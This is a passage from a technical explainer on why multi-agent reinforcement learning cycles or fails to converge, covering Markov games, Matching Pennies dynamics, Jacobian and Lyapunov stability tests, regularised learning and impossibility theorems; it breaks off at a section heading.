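# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning becomes unstable in simulated environments, and how regularisation stabilises it

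## What does it mean for learning agents in a shared environment to be stable?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of an environment, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and then faces a new state. Over many repetitions, a learning rule shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at the same time in one environment. Researchers apply it to board and video games, warehouse robots, driving and electronic markets. Training usually takes place in simulation, where trials use few resources.

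Proofs show that simple learning rules lead a single agent to optimal behaviour, but no such general proof exists for several agents, which may keep adjusting to one another indefinitely. A small game is enough to introduce the few definitions needed to make this precise.

### A game with two states

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game with two agents, here named Row and Column, and two states, 0 and 1. In each round both agents pick one of two actions at the same moment. In state 0 they play Matching Pennies: Row receives 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ. In state 1 Row receives the following:

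| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 0 | 3 |
| Row plays second action | 2 | −1 |

Column always receives the negative of Row's reward. After each round the game switches to the other state, whatever the agents did. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward k rounds ahead has weight $0.9^k$.

This is a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the joint action. With only one agent, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

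An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policies of all agents together form the joint policy. Suppose that in both states Row plays its first action with probability 0.8 and Column plays its first action with probability 0.25. Row's expected reward is then −0.3 per visit to state 0 and 1.75 per visit to state 1. The value function V gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state under the current joint policy. Here V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0), so V(0) is about 6.71 and V(1) about 7.79.

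Row does this well only because Column plays badly. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. At equilibrium in this game, both agents choose each action with equal probability in state 0. In state 1, Row does the same, while Column plays its first action two thirds of the time. Row's value from state 0 is then about 4.74. Every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium and may have several (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). But the existence of an equilibrium is not evidence that agents starting from other policies will reach it.

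### Why the single-agent proof stops working

Take Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms in the field. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimates, one for the long-run value of each action a in each state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, or step size. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two conditions under which a single Q-learner converges to the optimal values. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

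The proof rests on a contraction. On average the update pushes the table towards T(Q), where T is an operator that brings any two tables closer together:

$$\|T(Q) - T(Q')\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q - Q'\|_\infty$$

The norm here is the largest gap between matching entries. An operator with this property has exactly one fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. For Q-learning, the fixed point is the table of optimal values. This assumes that T stays the same each time it is applied.

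With other learners around, it isn't. From agent i's side, the other agents' policies sit inside the transition rule:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except i, $\pi_j$ is agent j's policy, and the T on the right is the game's own transition rule. Agent i's expected reward is averaged over the others' policies in the same way. If the others keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning's guarantee holds. Garrido-Merchán proves this reduction and points out that every simultaneous training run violates its assumption that the others' policies are fixed.

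In the toy game, suppose Column plays its first action with probability 0.25 in state 0. Row's first action then earns −0.5 on average and its second earns 0.5, so Row shifts towards the second. Column does better when the choices differ, so it then shifts towards its first action. Once Column's probability reaches 0.75, Row's first action earns 0.5 and its second earns −0.5, although the reward table has not changed. This drift in the rewards and transitions that one agent sees, caused by the other agents' learning, is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can also change while its own policy stays the same.

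If an agent applies its operator exactly, and the other agents' learning moves the fixed point by at most δ between applications, the agent's error e satisfies $e_{k+1} \le \gamma e_k + \delta$. The error therefore eventually falls to about δ/(1 − γ) or less, which is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99. So an agent can follow a slowly moving target fairly well, but the guarantee weakens as the agent gives more weight to the future. Good tracking also doesn't ensure convergence, because two agents with perfectly accurate values can keep changing their policies in response to each other forever.

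Joint learning can still converge in some games. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists classes of games with convergence proofs for particular algorithms. They include two-player zero-sum games and Markov potential games, in which a single shared function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. Outside such classes, whether learners settle or cycle depends on the specific interaction. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) makes this point and reports a case that does not settle. Failing to settle is not always bad for the agents. Albrecht and colleagues describe an idealised analysis of independent Q-learners in which the learners can play the Prisoner's Dilemma chaotically and still earn more on average than they would at the game's only equilibrium.

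### Two clocks

Since the optimisation argument breaks down, many researchers treat joint learning as a dynamical system: a rule that carries the agents' current policies to their next ones. There are two clocks in it. Environment time, t, ticks whenever the agents act and the state changes. Learning time, h, ticks whenever the agents update. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the system for two agents as

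$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)$$

$$\theta^1_{h+1} = g^1(\theta^1_h, \mathbf{s}_h, \mathbf{a}^1_h), \qquad \theta^2_{h+1} = g^2(\theta^2_h, \mathbf{s}_h, \mathbf{a}^2_h)$$

The parameters θ may be a table of values or the weights of a neural network. The bold symbols are the states and the agent's own actions collected since the last update. Agent 2's parameters do not appear in agent 1's update, but they affect it indirectly. The parameters θ² determine agent 2's actions, which help determine the next states through f, and those states are inputs to g¹. Agent 2 also affects the update through agent 1's rewards, and in a game with only one state this is the only way it can do so. The full version adds noise from exploration, random transitions and gradients estimated on samples.

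The mathematics becomes manageable when agents interact with the environment much more often than they update their policies. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) let the number of interactions between updates go to infinity, so chance averages out and the learning rule becomes deterministic. While the policies are fixed, the transition probabilities under them determine the long-run share of time the environment spends in each state (half in each state in the toy game).

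Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, split the learning clock again. Their agents learn values quickly and change policies slowly, so the values are nearly correct for whatever the current policies are. Without regularisation, the probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ that agent i chooses action a in state s then follows

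$$\frac{d\pi_i(a \mid s)}{dt} = \beta\,\pi_i(a \mid s)\,A_i(s,a)$$

where β is the policy learning rate and $A_i(s,a)$ is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the average for that state. An action gains probability when that amount is positive. The equation looks local, but it isn't: the values include discounted future rewards, so a change of policy in one state can alter the learning in all the others.

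Both derivations are idealised and exclude environments that get stuck in part of their state space. Geng and colleagues also exclude state sequences locked into a fixed rhythm, as in the toy game. Real runs use finite samples and speeds that are closer together. Barfuss and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise alone created oscillations.

### Where the learning path can go

The simplest outcome is a fixed point, a joint policy that the update leaves unchanged. A fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the equation above, an action with probability zero stays at zero, so every deterministic joint policy is a fixed point, including bad ones. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policies themselves approach an equilibrium, not only their average over time.

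A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths approach and then repeat. In some games, closed loops don't attract nearby paths. Each starting point has its own loop, and a small push moves the agents to a neighbouring one. Quasi-periodic motion combines two or more rhythms whose periods have no common multiple, so the path never exactly repeats, but neighbouring paths stay close. Chaotic paths also stay within bounds without repeating, but neighbouring paths separate exponentially, so a tiny difference at the start soon ruins any forecast.

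The last possibility is divergence, where the path leaves every bounded region. Action probabilities cannot diverge because they lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that spirals outward approaches the edge of its range, where the probabilities of some actions are close to 0. The parameters that determine these probabilities can still grow without limit.

These behaviours occur even in small systems. Geng and colleagues find closed orbits, then quasi-periodic motion, then chaos in a two-state Matching Pennies game as the discount factor rises. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), three independent Q-learners competing over a resource keep oscillating together. The cycles also appear under gradient ascent, so they are unlikely to be specific to Q-learning.

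A reward curve may not show any of this. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the policies can cycle forever while both agents' average reward stays at zero, which looks like convergence on a plot. Noise makes the categories even harder to tell apart, because random shocks can sustain an oscillation that would otherwise die out, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues call a quasi-cycle.

### Testing an equilibrium with eigenvalues

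Learning agents are stable at an equilibrium if they return to it after a small disturbance. If the vector x contains all the agents' policy parameters, the learning rule can be written as dx/dt = F(x). The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entries measure how each component of F responds to a small change in each component of x, evaluated at the equilibrium. A small deviation ε from the equilibrium then follows dε/dt ≈ Jε.

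Each eigenvalue μ = a + ib of J makes a deviation from the equilibrium grow or shrink like $e^{at}$ while it rotates at speed b. If every a is negative, the agents return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. If any a is positive, almost every small disturbance drives them away from it. If the largest a is exactly zero, stability depends on the terms that the approximation dropped.

Actual training moves in steps, $x_{h+1} = x_h + \alpha F(x_h)$, and this changes the condition. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 + αμ, so stability requires |1 + αμ| < 1 for every eigenvalue. For negative a, that works out as

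$$\alpha < \frac{-2a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

When a = −0.1 and there is no rotation (b = 0), any step size below 20 is stable. Adding rotation with b = 1 lowers the limit to about 0.2, which is a hundred times smaller.

If the learning dynamics are purely rotational, no step size is usable. Garrido-Merchán gives the smallest example, in which one agent controls a number x and receives xy, while the other controls y and receives −xy. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are ±i. In continuous time, the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Each discrete step of size α multiplies that distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which exceeds 1 for every α, so a smaller step only slows the growth. At α = 0.1, the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in two hundred steps. A single agent climbing the gradient of one smooth objective doesn't have this problem, because its Jacobian is symmetric and has only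 real eigenvalues.

The test is local, so a stable equilibrium may still attract only the paths that start close to it.

### Lyapunov exponents

The Lyapunov exponent applies along a whole path and needs no equilibrium. Start two copies of the learning process with parameters a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, write $d_h$ for their distance after h updates, and measure the average exponential rate at which they separate:

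$$\lambda = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{\ln d_h - \ln d_0}{h}$$

The initial gap must be vanishingly small because two bounded paths cannot keep separating forever. A negative exponent means the copies converge. A value near zero goes with cycles or quasi-periodic motion, and a positive value goes with chaos if the path stays bounded. The outward spiral above has a positive exponent, about 0.005 per step, but it is not chaotic because it does not stay bounded.

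A small positive Lyapunov exponent estimated from noisy runs is weak evidence of chaos by itself. Rudd-Jones and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.039 for neural-network Q-learners in Matching Pennies, enough to double the gap between nearby trajectories roughly every 18 steps. They considered it alongside their other diagnostics and interpreted the behaviour as cycling.

### Three things called instability

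Most of this section has concerned policies that do not settle. People also call a simulation unstable when its environment oscillates or collapses, or when numerical values grow out of control during training. These are separate failures. In the toy game, the state alternates forever even if both agents keep to their equilibrium policies. A simulated fishery can collapse under policies that stopped changing long ago. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the policies can cycle even though the environment never changes and every number in the program stays well within bounds.

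"Parameter explosion" causes similar confusion because it is not a settled technical term. It can mean that the number of quantities to learn or set grows very fast, as when each extra agent adds its own network weights and multiplies the number of joint actions. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this scaling problem. The term can also mean that learned quantities such as value estimates, weights or gradients grow in size without bound. Capping the gradients may stop this growth while the policies keep cycling as before.

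## Why do agents that each improve their own policy end up cycling?

Two agents with opposed interests can cycle even if their environment never changes. One example is Matching Pennies without the second state of the earlier game. Row wants the choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. If Row plays its first action with probability p and Column plays its first with probability q, Row's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

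When p and q are both above one half, Row gains by raising p and Column gains by lowering q. Once q drops below one half, Row gains by lowering p instead. Once p is also below one half, Column gains by raising q, and after q passes one half, Row starts raising p again. The pair returns to where it started, even though each agent always moved in the direction that improved its own payoff.

### The rotation, calculated

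The algebra is easiest in log-odds, $z_1 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for Row and $z_2 = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for Column. Both are zero at the equilibrium, where p = q = 1/2. Row's first action earns 2q − 1 and its second earns 1 − 2q. Under the learning equation introduced earlier, in which an action gains probability in proportion to its advantage, Row's log-odds rise at a rate equal to the gap between those two payoffs (with the learning rate β set to 1). The same holds for Column with the sign reversed:

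$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = 2(2q-1) = 2\tanh\frac{z_2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -2(2p-1) = -2\tanh\frac{z_1}{2}$$

For small u, tanh u is close to u, so near the equilibrium

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = z_2, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -z_1$$

The Jacobian of this system has eigenvalues ±i, so small deviations rotate without growing or shrinking, completing one lap every 2π units of learning time. The diagonal entries are zero because Row's payoff is linear in p, so changing p does not alter which of Row's actions is better. The other two entries have opposite signs because whatever helps Row hurts Column.

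The eigenvalue test is inconclusive when the real parts are zero, but in this game the learning paths can be calculated exactly. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along each path, so each path is a closed loop around the equilibrium. If a pair of agents starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.0225, and both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. If training stops when p is 0.9, the resulting policy loses 0.8 per round to a well-informed opponent.

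### Why smaller steps only slow the spiral

Near the equilibrium, Matching Pennies follows the same equations as the earlier game with payoffs xy and −xy, so each training step of size α again multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α²:

$$(z_1+\alpha z_2)^2 + (z_2-\alpha z_1)^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(z_1^2+z_2^2)$$

At α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps and grows by 37% per 63-step lap. At α = 0.01, it doubles about every 13,900 steps and grows by 3% per lap.

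Each learning step points along the tangent to the loop through the current point. Because the loops are convex in log-odds, a straight step along the tangent lands outside the loop, however short it is. The overshoot per step is proportional to α², where α is the step size, but the number of steps needed to cover the same stretch of the loop is proportional to 1/α, so the total error is proportional to α. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten therefore lets the agents travel ten times as far around the loop before they accumulate the same error, but any step size above zero still produces some error.

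If the step sizes shrink during training, the total growth in the linear system is the product of all the factors $\sqrt{1+\alpha_h^2}$, which stays finite only if the sum of the squared step sizes is finite. With $\alpha_h = 1/h$, the distance to the equilibrium less than doubles over all of training, but the agents keep circling, ever more slowly, and never get closer. This schedule satisfies both conditions that guarantee convergence for a single Q-learner.

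With $\alpha_h$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, a common choice in online learning, the sum of $\alpha_h^2$ is infinite and the spiral keeps growing. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) extends this to other zero-sum games, where multiplicative weights, the discrete version of the rule above, still carries play to the edge of the policy space under such a schedule. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) stresses that this outward drift occurs even when the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability.

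Noise has a similar effect. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the payoffs that agents observe and keeps time continuous, so step size plays no part. In Matching Pennies and a wider class of games that cycle without noise, the agents then leave any region of fully mixed policies in finite time on average, and their average time to return is infinite. This happens because the function that was constant along each loop is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at the equilibrium, so random pushes in all directions raise it on average. Individual runs may still return, but they cannot converge, because the only possible limits under this noise are pure Nash equilibria, in which each agent always plays one action, and Matching Pennies has none. Agents that estimate their payoffs from samples face some version of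 this problem whatever their step size.

### Why a different regulariser does not help

Multiplicative weights is one member of a large family known as follow-the-regularised-leader. Each agent i keeps a running total $y_i$ of what each of its actions would have earned so far. It then plays the policy that maximises that total minus a convex penalty $h_i$, the regulariser:

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = v_i(x), \qquad x_i = \arg\max_{x_i'}\left\{\langle y_i, x_i'\rangle - h_i(x_i')\right\}$$

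Here x is the joint policy, $v_i(x)$ is the vector of current payoffs for agent i's actions, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Without the penalty, the agent would put all its probability on the action with the highest total payoff so far. A negative entropy penalty gives the equations above, and a penalty of half the squared length of the policy vector gives a form of projected gradient ascent.

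*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that changing the regulariser does not stop the cycling in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as Poincaré recurrence. This holds for any continuous, strictly convex regulariser that meets a mild smoothness condition, even if the two agents use different ones.

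The proof uses the running totals instead of the policies. Each agent's totals grow at rates that depend only on the other agent's policy. Because no agent's totals directly affect their own rates of change, the flow has zero divergence. A cloud of starting points can stretch and bend as learning proceeds, but its volume stays the same, so it cannot contract onto a point.

That alone does not rule out convergence of the policies, because the running totals could run off to infinity while the policies settle down. This happens in games where one action is always best. To exclude it, Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a conserved quantity. With x* a fully mixed equilibrium, let

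$$G = \sum_i \left[h_i^*(y_i) - \langle y_i, x_i^*\rangle\right], \qquad h_i^*(y_i) = \max_{x_i'}\left\{\langle y_i, x_i'\rangle - h_i(x_i')\right\}$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \sum_i \langle v_i(x),\, x_i - x_i^*\rangle$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the regulariser. In a zero-sum game the two agents' current payoffs cancel. The two remaining terms also cancel, because an agent that plays its part of a fully mixed equilibrium earns the value of the game against any opponent. So G is constant, which keeps the differences between the running totals bounded. The totals themselves can drift together, but only their differences affect the policy. A flow that preserves volume and stays bounded is recurrent (Poincaré's theorem), which completes the proof. For Matching Pennies with the entropy regulariser, G equals −½ ln[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)], which is another form of the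 constant found above.

The regulariser sets the shape of the orbits and nothing more. It translates a record of payoffs into a policy without altering the payoffs that enter the record. (A penalty that is part of the payoff itself does add a pull towards the centre, and this can stop the rotation.)

In Matching Pennies the loops close exactly, but in larger games a path may keep returning close to its start without closing. The recurrence theorem also covers networks of agents who play zero-sum games in pairs, and games in which one agent's payoffs are rescaled. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends it to harmonic games, in which a weighted version of the sum for dG/dt is zero at every joint policy. If a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the agents first abandon every action that no equilibrium uses. They then cycle among the remaining actions, unless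 the game's only equilibrium is pure.

### Averages can converge while play keeps moving

In Matching Pennies, each player's average policy over a full cycle equals the equilibrium policy. Row's log-odds return to their starting value at the end of the cycle, so their rate of change, 2(2q − 1), must average zero over the cycle. The average of q is therefore exactly one half, whatever the size of the cycle, and the same argument applies to p.

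The general version uses regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned on average by playing its best fixed policy against the same opponents. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that an agent's regret after time t under follow-the-regularised-leader is at most Ω/t, where Ω is the gap between the largest and smallest values of its regulariser. With two actions and an entropy regulariser, Ω is ln 2, so regret is below 0.007 after 100 units of time. In a zero-sum game, when both agents' regret approaches zero, their average policies approach equilibrium.

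Measuring regret does not show whether the agents' policies settle or cycle forever. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) gives an extreme case. Regret vanishes under gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, yet in games with two actions per agent, the same algorithm drives the policies to the boundary of the policy space.

Averaging is workable when a policy is a table of probabilities. It is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. It is also less useful outside zero-sum games, where vanishing regret only brings the average joint behaviour to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions from which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such a distribution in which agents play only actions that are strictly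 worse than some alternative, whatever the others do.

### Could a cleverer rule always converge?

In zero-sum games, optimistic methods improve on the plain rule by extrapolating the recent trend in payoffs. They replace the current payoff vector $v_h$ with $2v_h - v_{h-1}$. In the linear system above, this change turns the outward spiral into an inward one. At α = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium eventually halves about every 137 steps, whereas under the plain rule it doubles about every 139. According to the survey in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), the current policies under optimistic multiplicative weights converge in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Later work proved that the error falls by a constant factor per step, but the factor depends on the game. Extrapolation also works in harmonic games.

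*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some games no rule of a certain kind converges, in a particular sense, to the set of Nash equilibria. The theorem covers every continuous rule that computes the next joint policy from the current one alone. It excludes rules that use randomness or remember past play, so it does not apply directly to optimistic methods or to most deep reinforcement learning.

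Milionis and colleagues count a learning rule as convergent if its chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. A joint policy is chain recurrent if the agents can leave it and return to it by following the rule with the help of a few jumps, however small the jumps must be. Fixed points and cycles qualify, and so do near-cycles that an arbitrarily small rounding error could close. They use this set because a theorem by Charles Conley states that every path of a dynamical system approaches it.

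The game in their proof comes from earlier work by Kohlberg and Mertens. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria, all except (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Moving through them in the order (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1) changes only one agent's action at each step. That agent is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The full set of equilibria is a closed ring made up of these six cells and the mixtures between neighbouring ones.

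The ring has a hole that the space of all joint policies lacks. If a rule converged in the required sense, the ring would attract the entire space, and the two would have the same Conley index, a topological invariant that records such holes. Their indices differ, so no such rule exists.

In any game, including this one, a rule that picks one Nash equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it will reach it from every starting point. Milionis and colleagues therefore put the result too strongly, as a statement about ordinary convergence, when they say that under any dynamics some starting points do not end up at a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes this point, and two of its authors also helped prove the original theorem.

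Because of the ring, the simple rule does not meet the stricter definition. Suppose the chosen equilibrium is (1, 1) and the agents slow to a halt at any equilibrium they reach. Tiny pushes can move them around the ring to (2, 2), and one more can push them off it. The rule then leads them back through the interior to (1, 1). Every path without pushes ends at an equilibrium, but the interior points on this route lie on a near-cycle.

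The game is also degenerate. Exact ties between payoffs give it a continuum of equilibria, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks those ties. Milionis and colleagues prove that a rule satisfying their definition exists for every nondegenerate game. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. This result covers ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on exact ties. It still requires the chain recurrent set to match the full set of approximate equilibria.

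### The cost of computing a step

Convergent rules exist for almost all games, but nobody trains with them because the simple rule must be given an equilibrium before it starts. Biggar and colleagues ask whether a convergent rule could be locally tractable, meaning that the agents can compute each step in time polynomial in the size of the game. Such a rule could still take an enormous number of steps.

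There is almost certainly no fast way to compute the step for the rule that heads straight to an equilibrium. Evaluating the rule once gives a direction, which defines a line, and Biggar and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds any equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to compute equilibria. This would imply P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and few complexity theorists expect that.

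The second family of rules divides the policy space into regions with different target equilibria and blends the update directions at the borders. If these updates could be computed quickly, NP would equal RP, which is equally unlikely. More generally, suppose a rule has a progress measure that improves at every step until the agents reach equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure could be computed quickly, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS.

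The general case remains open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a locally tractable rule converged in every game, then P = PPAD. They also explain why this will be hard to prove. The usual strategy would be to query a hypothetical rule at a modest number of points and extract an equilibrium from the outputs. However, they show that a convergent rule can return tiny steps for all those queries, and these steps could have been computed without the rule. For nondegenerate games, the evidence therefore suggests that the obstacle is computational, though it is weaker than an impossibility theorem.

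### When the cycle itself attracts

The loops in Matching Pennies do not attract nearby trajectories, but some other games have a true limit cycle. Lloyd Shapley found the classic example in 1964. In a version with payoffs of 0 and 1, both agents have three actions. Row earns 1 when the choices match, and Column earns 1 when it plays the action after Row's, with action 1 following action 3. The only equilibrium is for both to play all three actions with equal probability.

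If both agents use fictitious play, in which each plays the best response to the other's average behaviour so far, they cycle through the action pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1). In the long run, they stay at each pair about 1.47 times as long as at the one before, because the longer they have played, the more new play it takes to shift the averages enough for one of them to switch. Each full cycle therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous one. When a cycle ends, it accounts for about nine tenths of all play so far, so even the averages never settle.

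The agents do better overall in the cycle than at the equilibrium, because their combined reward is 1 at every point in the cycle and only two thirds at the equilibrium.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test for which cycles attract. Between two switches, the agents' accumulated payoffs grow along a straight line, so a matrix can map their values at one switch to their values at the next. Multiplying these matrices around the cycle gives the map for a whole lap. The cycle attracts if this map has a single dominant eigenvalue that is real and greater than 1, and if the matching eigenvector describes a lap that visits every stop in the right order and spends positive time at each. In the 0-and-1 version of Shapley's game, the eigenvalue is about 9.9, so each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before.

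For a cycle of four stops, like the one in Matching Pennies, the map leaves the two agents' relative payoff totals unchanged. All laps then take the same time, no loop attracts its neighbours, and average play converges to equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite an earlier theorem that, in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium, average play along a longer cycle does not converge.

The paper's other main result is that a cycle is stable under the continuous version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the continuous version of multiplicative weights, a smoother learning rule. Under multiplicative weights, the policies approach each pure joint action in turn and stay near it longer on every lap. A training run could easily look finished during one of these pauses.

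Sometimes comparing payoffs is enough to identify a stable cycle, without computing eigenvalues. The method draws an arrow from one pure joint action to another whenever a single agent would gain by making that change. If a cycle of arrows has no arrow leading out of it, it attracts nearby paths under multiplicative weights in continuous time. Cycles of four joint actions are again the special case, because the agents stay near those four actions but their paths need not approach one common orbit. The result applies to a well-known game by James Jordan with three agents and two actions each. Because the condition depends only on which changes are improvements, small errors in a simulation's reward values will not remove such a cycle.

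### Where learning does settle

Changing one sign in Matching Pennies removes the rotation. If Column also earns 1 when the choices match, the linear system becomes $dz_1/dt = z_2$ and $dz_2/dt = z_1$, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Almost every path then leaves the mixed equilibrium and ends with both agents always choosing the same action.

This is a potential game: one function Φ of the joint policy rises by exactly what an agent gains whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Traffic models in which drivers choose between shared roads are a standard example. With $\pi_i(a)$ the probability of action a and $A_i(a)$ its advantage, the learning equation gives

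$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,A_i(a)^2 \ge 0$$

All the agents climb the same hill, and a path that always climbs cannot return to its starting height.

Steady improvement does not guarantee convergence. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues, 2026) constructs a smooth objective that follow-the-regularised-leader never decreases, although the learner always has a clear direction of improvement that it does not take. The rule acts on accumulated gradients, so a variable that has built up a negative total stays at zero until positive gradients cancel that total, and in this construction they never do. This problem does not arise in potential games with finitely many actions, because Φ is a polynomial. For these games, Anagnostides and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium from any starting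 point, with the squared-length regulariser and in continuous time. Large discrete steps can still overshoot, and the paper cites work in which this produces chaos even in potential games.

Strictly monotone games are the other main case. In these games, for any two different joint policies x and x′,

$$\sum_i \langle v_i(x) - v_i(x'),\, x_i - x_i'\rangle < 0$$

No agent gains by leaving the equilibrium x*, so $\langle v_i(x^*), x_i - x_i^*\rangle$ is at most zero for each agent. With x′ = x*, the inequality then implies that the earlier expression for dG/dt is strictly negative everywhere except at x*. So G, which stays constant in Matching Pennies, here falls until the agents reach the equilibrium.

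No game with finitely many actions and ordinary expected payoffs is strictly monotone. If two joint policies differ only in agent i's part, $v_i$ is the same for both because it depends only on the other agents' policies, so the sum is zero. Strict monotonicity requires payoffs that curve downwards in the agent's own choice. For example, suppose one agent chooses a number x and receives xy − cx²/2, while the other chooses y and receives −xy − cy²/2. The eigenvalues are −c ± i, so for any positive c the agents spiral inward instead of circling, provided the steps are small enough.

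*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that, among games without ties that have at least one pure equilibrium, the share that are potential games vanishes extremely fast as the number of players grows. Agents can still reach a pure equilibrium in most of the others by following a very simple random rule. In each round, every agent either switches to its best response or, with some fixed probability, repeats its last action. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown that no rule this simple can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Johnston and colleagues prove that this rule fails in only an exponentially small share of such games without ties, provided the players are numerous relative to their actions.

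The random pauses let the agents leave a cycle by changing actions one at a time. However, the count treats all rankings of outcomes as equally likely, and the rankings in a designed simulation are not drawn at random. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the search takes, and it does not cover games with no pure equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies.

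## How does an environment that responds to the agents make cycling worse?

In one-shot Matching Pennies, an agent's best action depends only on what the other agent is doing now. In a Markov game, it also depends on where the action leads. When agent i compares actions a and a′ in state s, the difference between their long-run values is

$$\big[R_i(s,a)-R_i(s,a')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T_i(s'\mid s,a)-T_i(s'\mid s,a')\big]V_i(s')$$

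Here $R_i$ is the expected immediate reward and $T_i$ gives the transition probabilities, both averaged over the other agents' current policies. The first bracket is the one-shot game. The sum after it is the contribution of future rewards, which is zero whenever both actions lead to the same next states. A high discount factor therefore doesn't make cycling worse by itself. In the opening example, γ is 0.9, but the state switches after every round whatever the agents do, so learning in one state has no effect on learning in the other.

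When actions do affect the state, they create a feedback loop. When one agent changes its policy, it alters the transition probabilities and therefore every agent's long-run values. Those values then determine how the agents change their policies next.

### The loop in a game with two states

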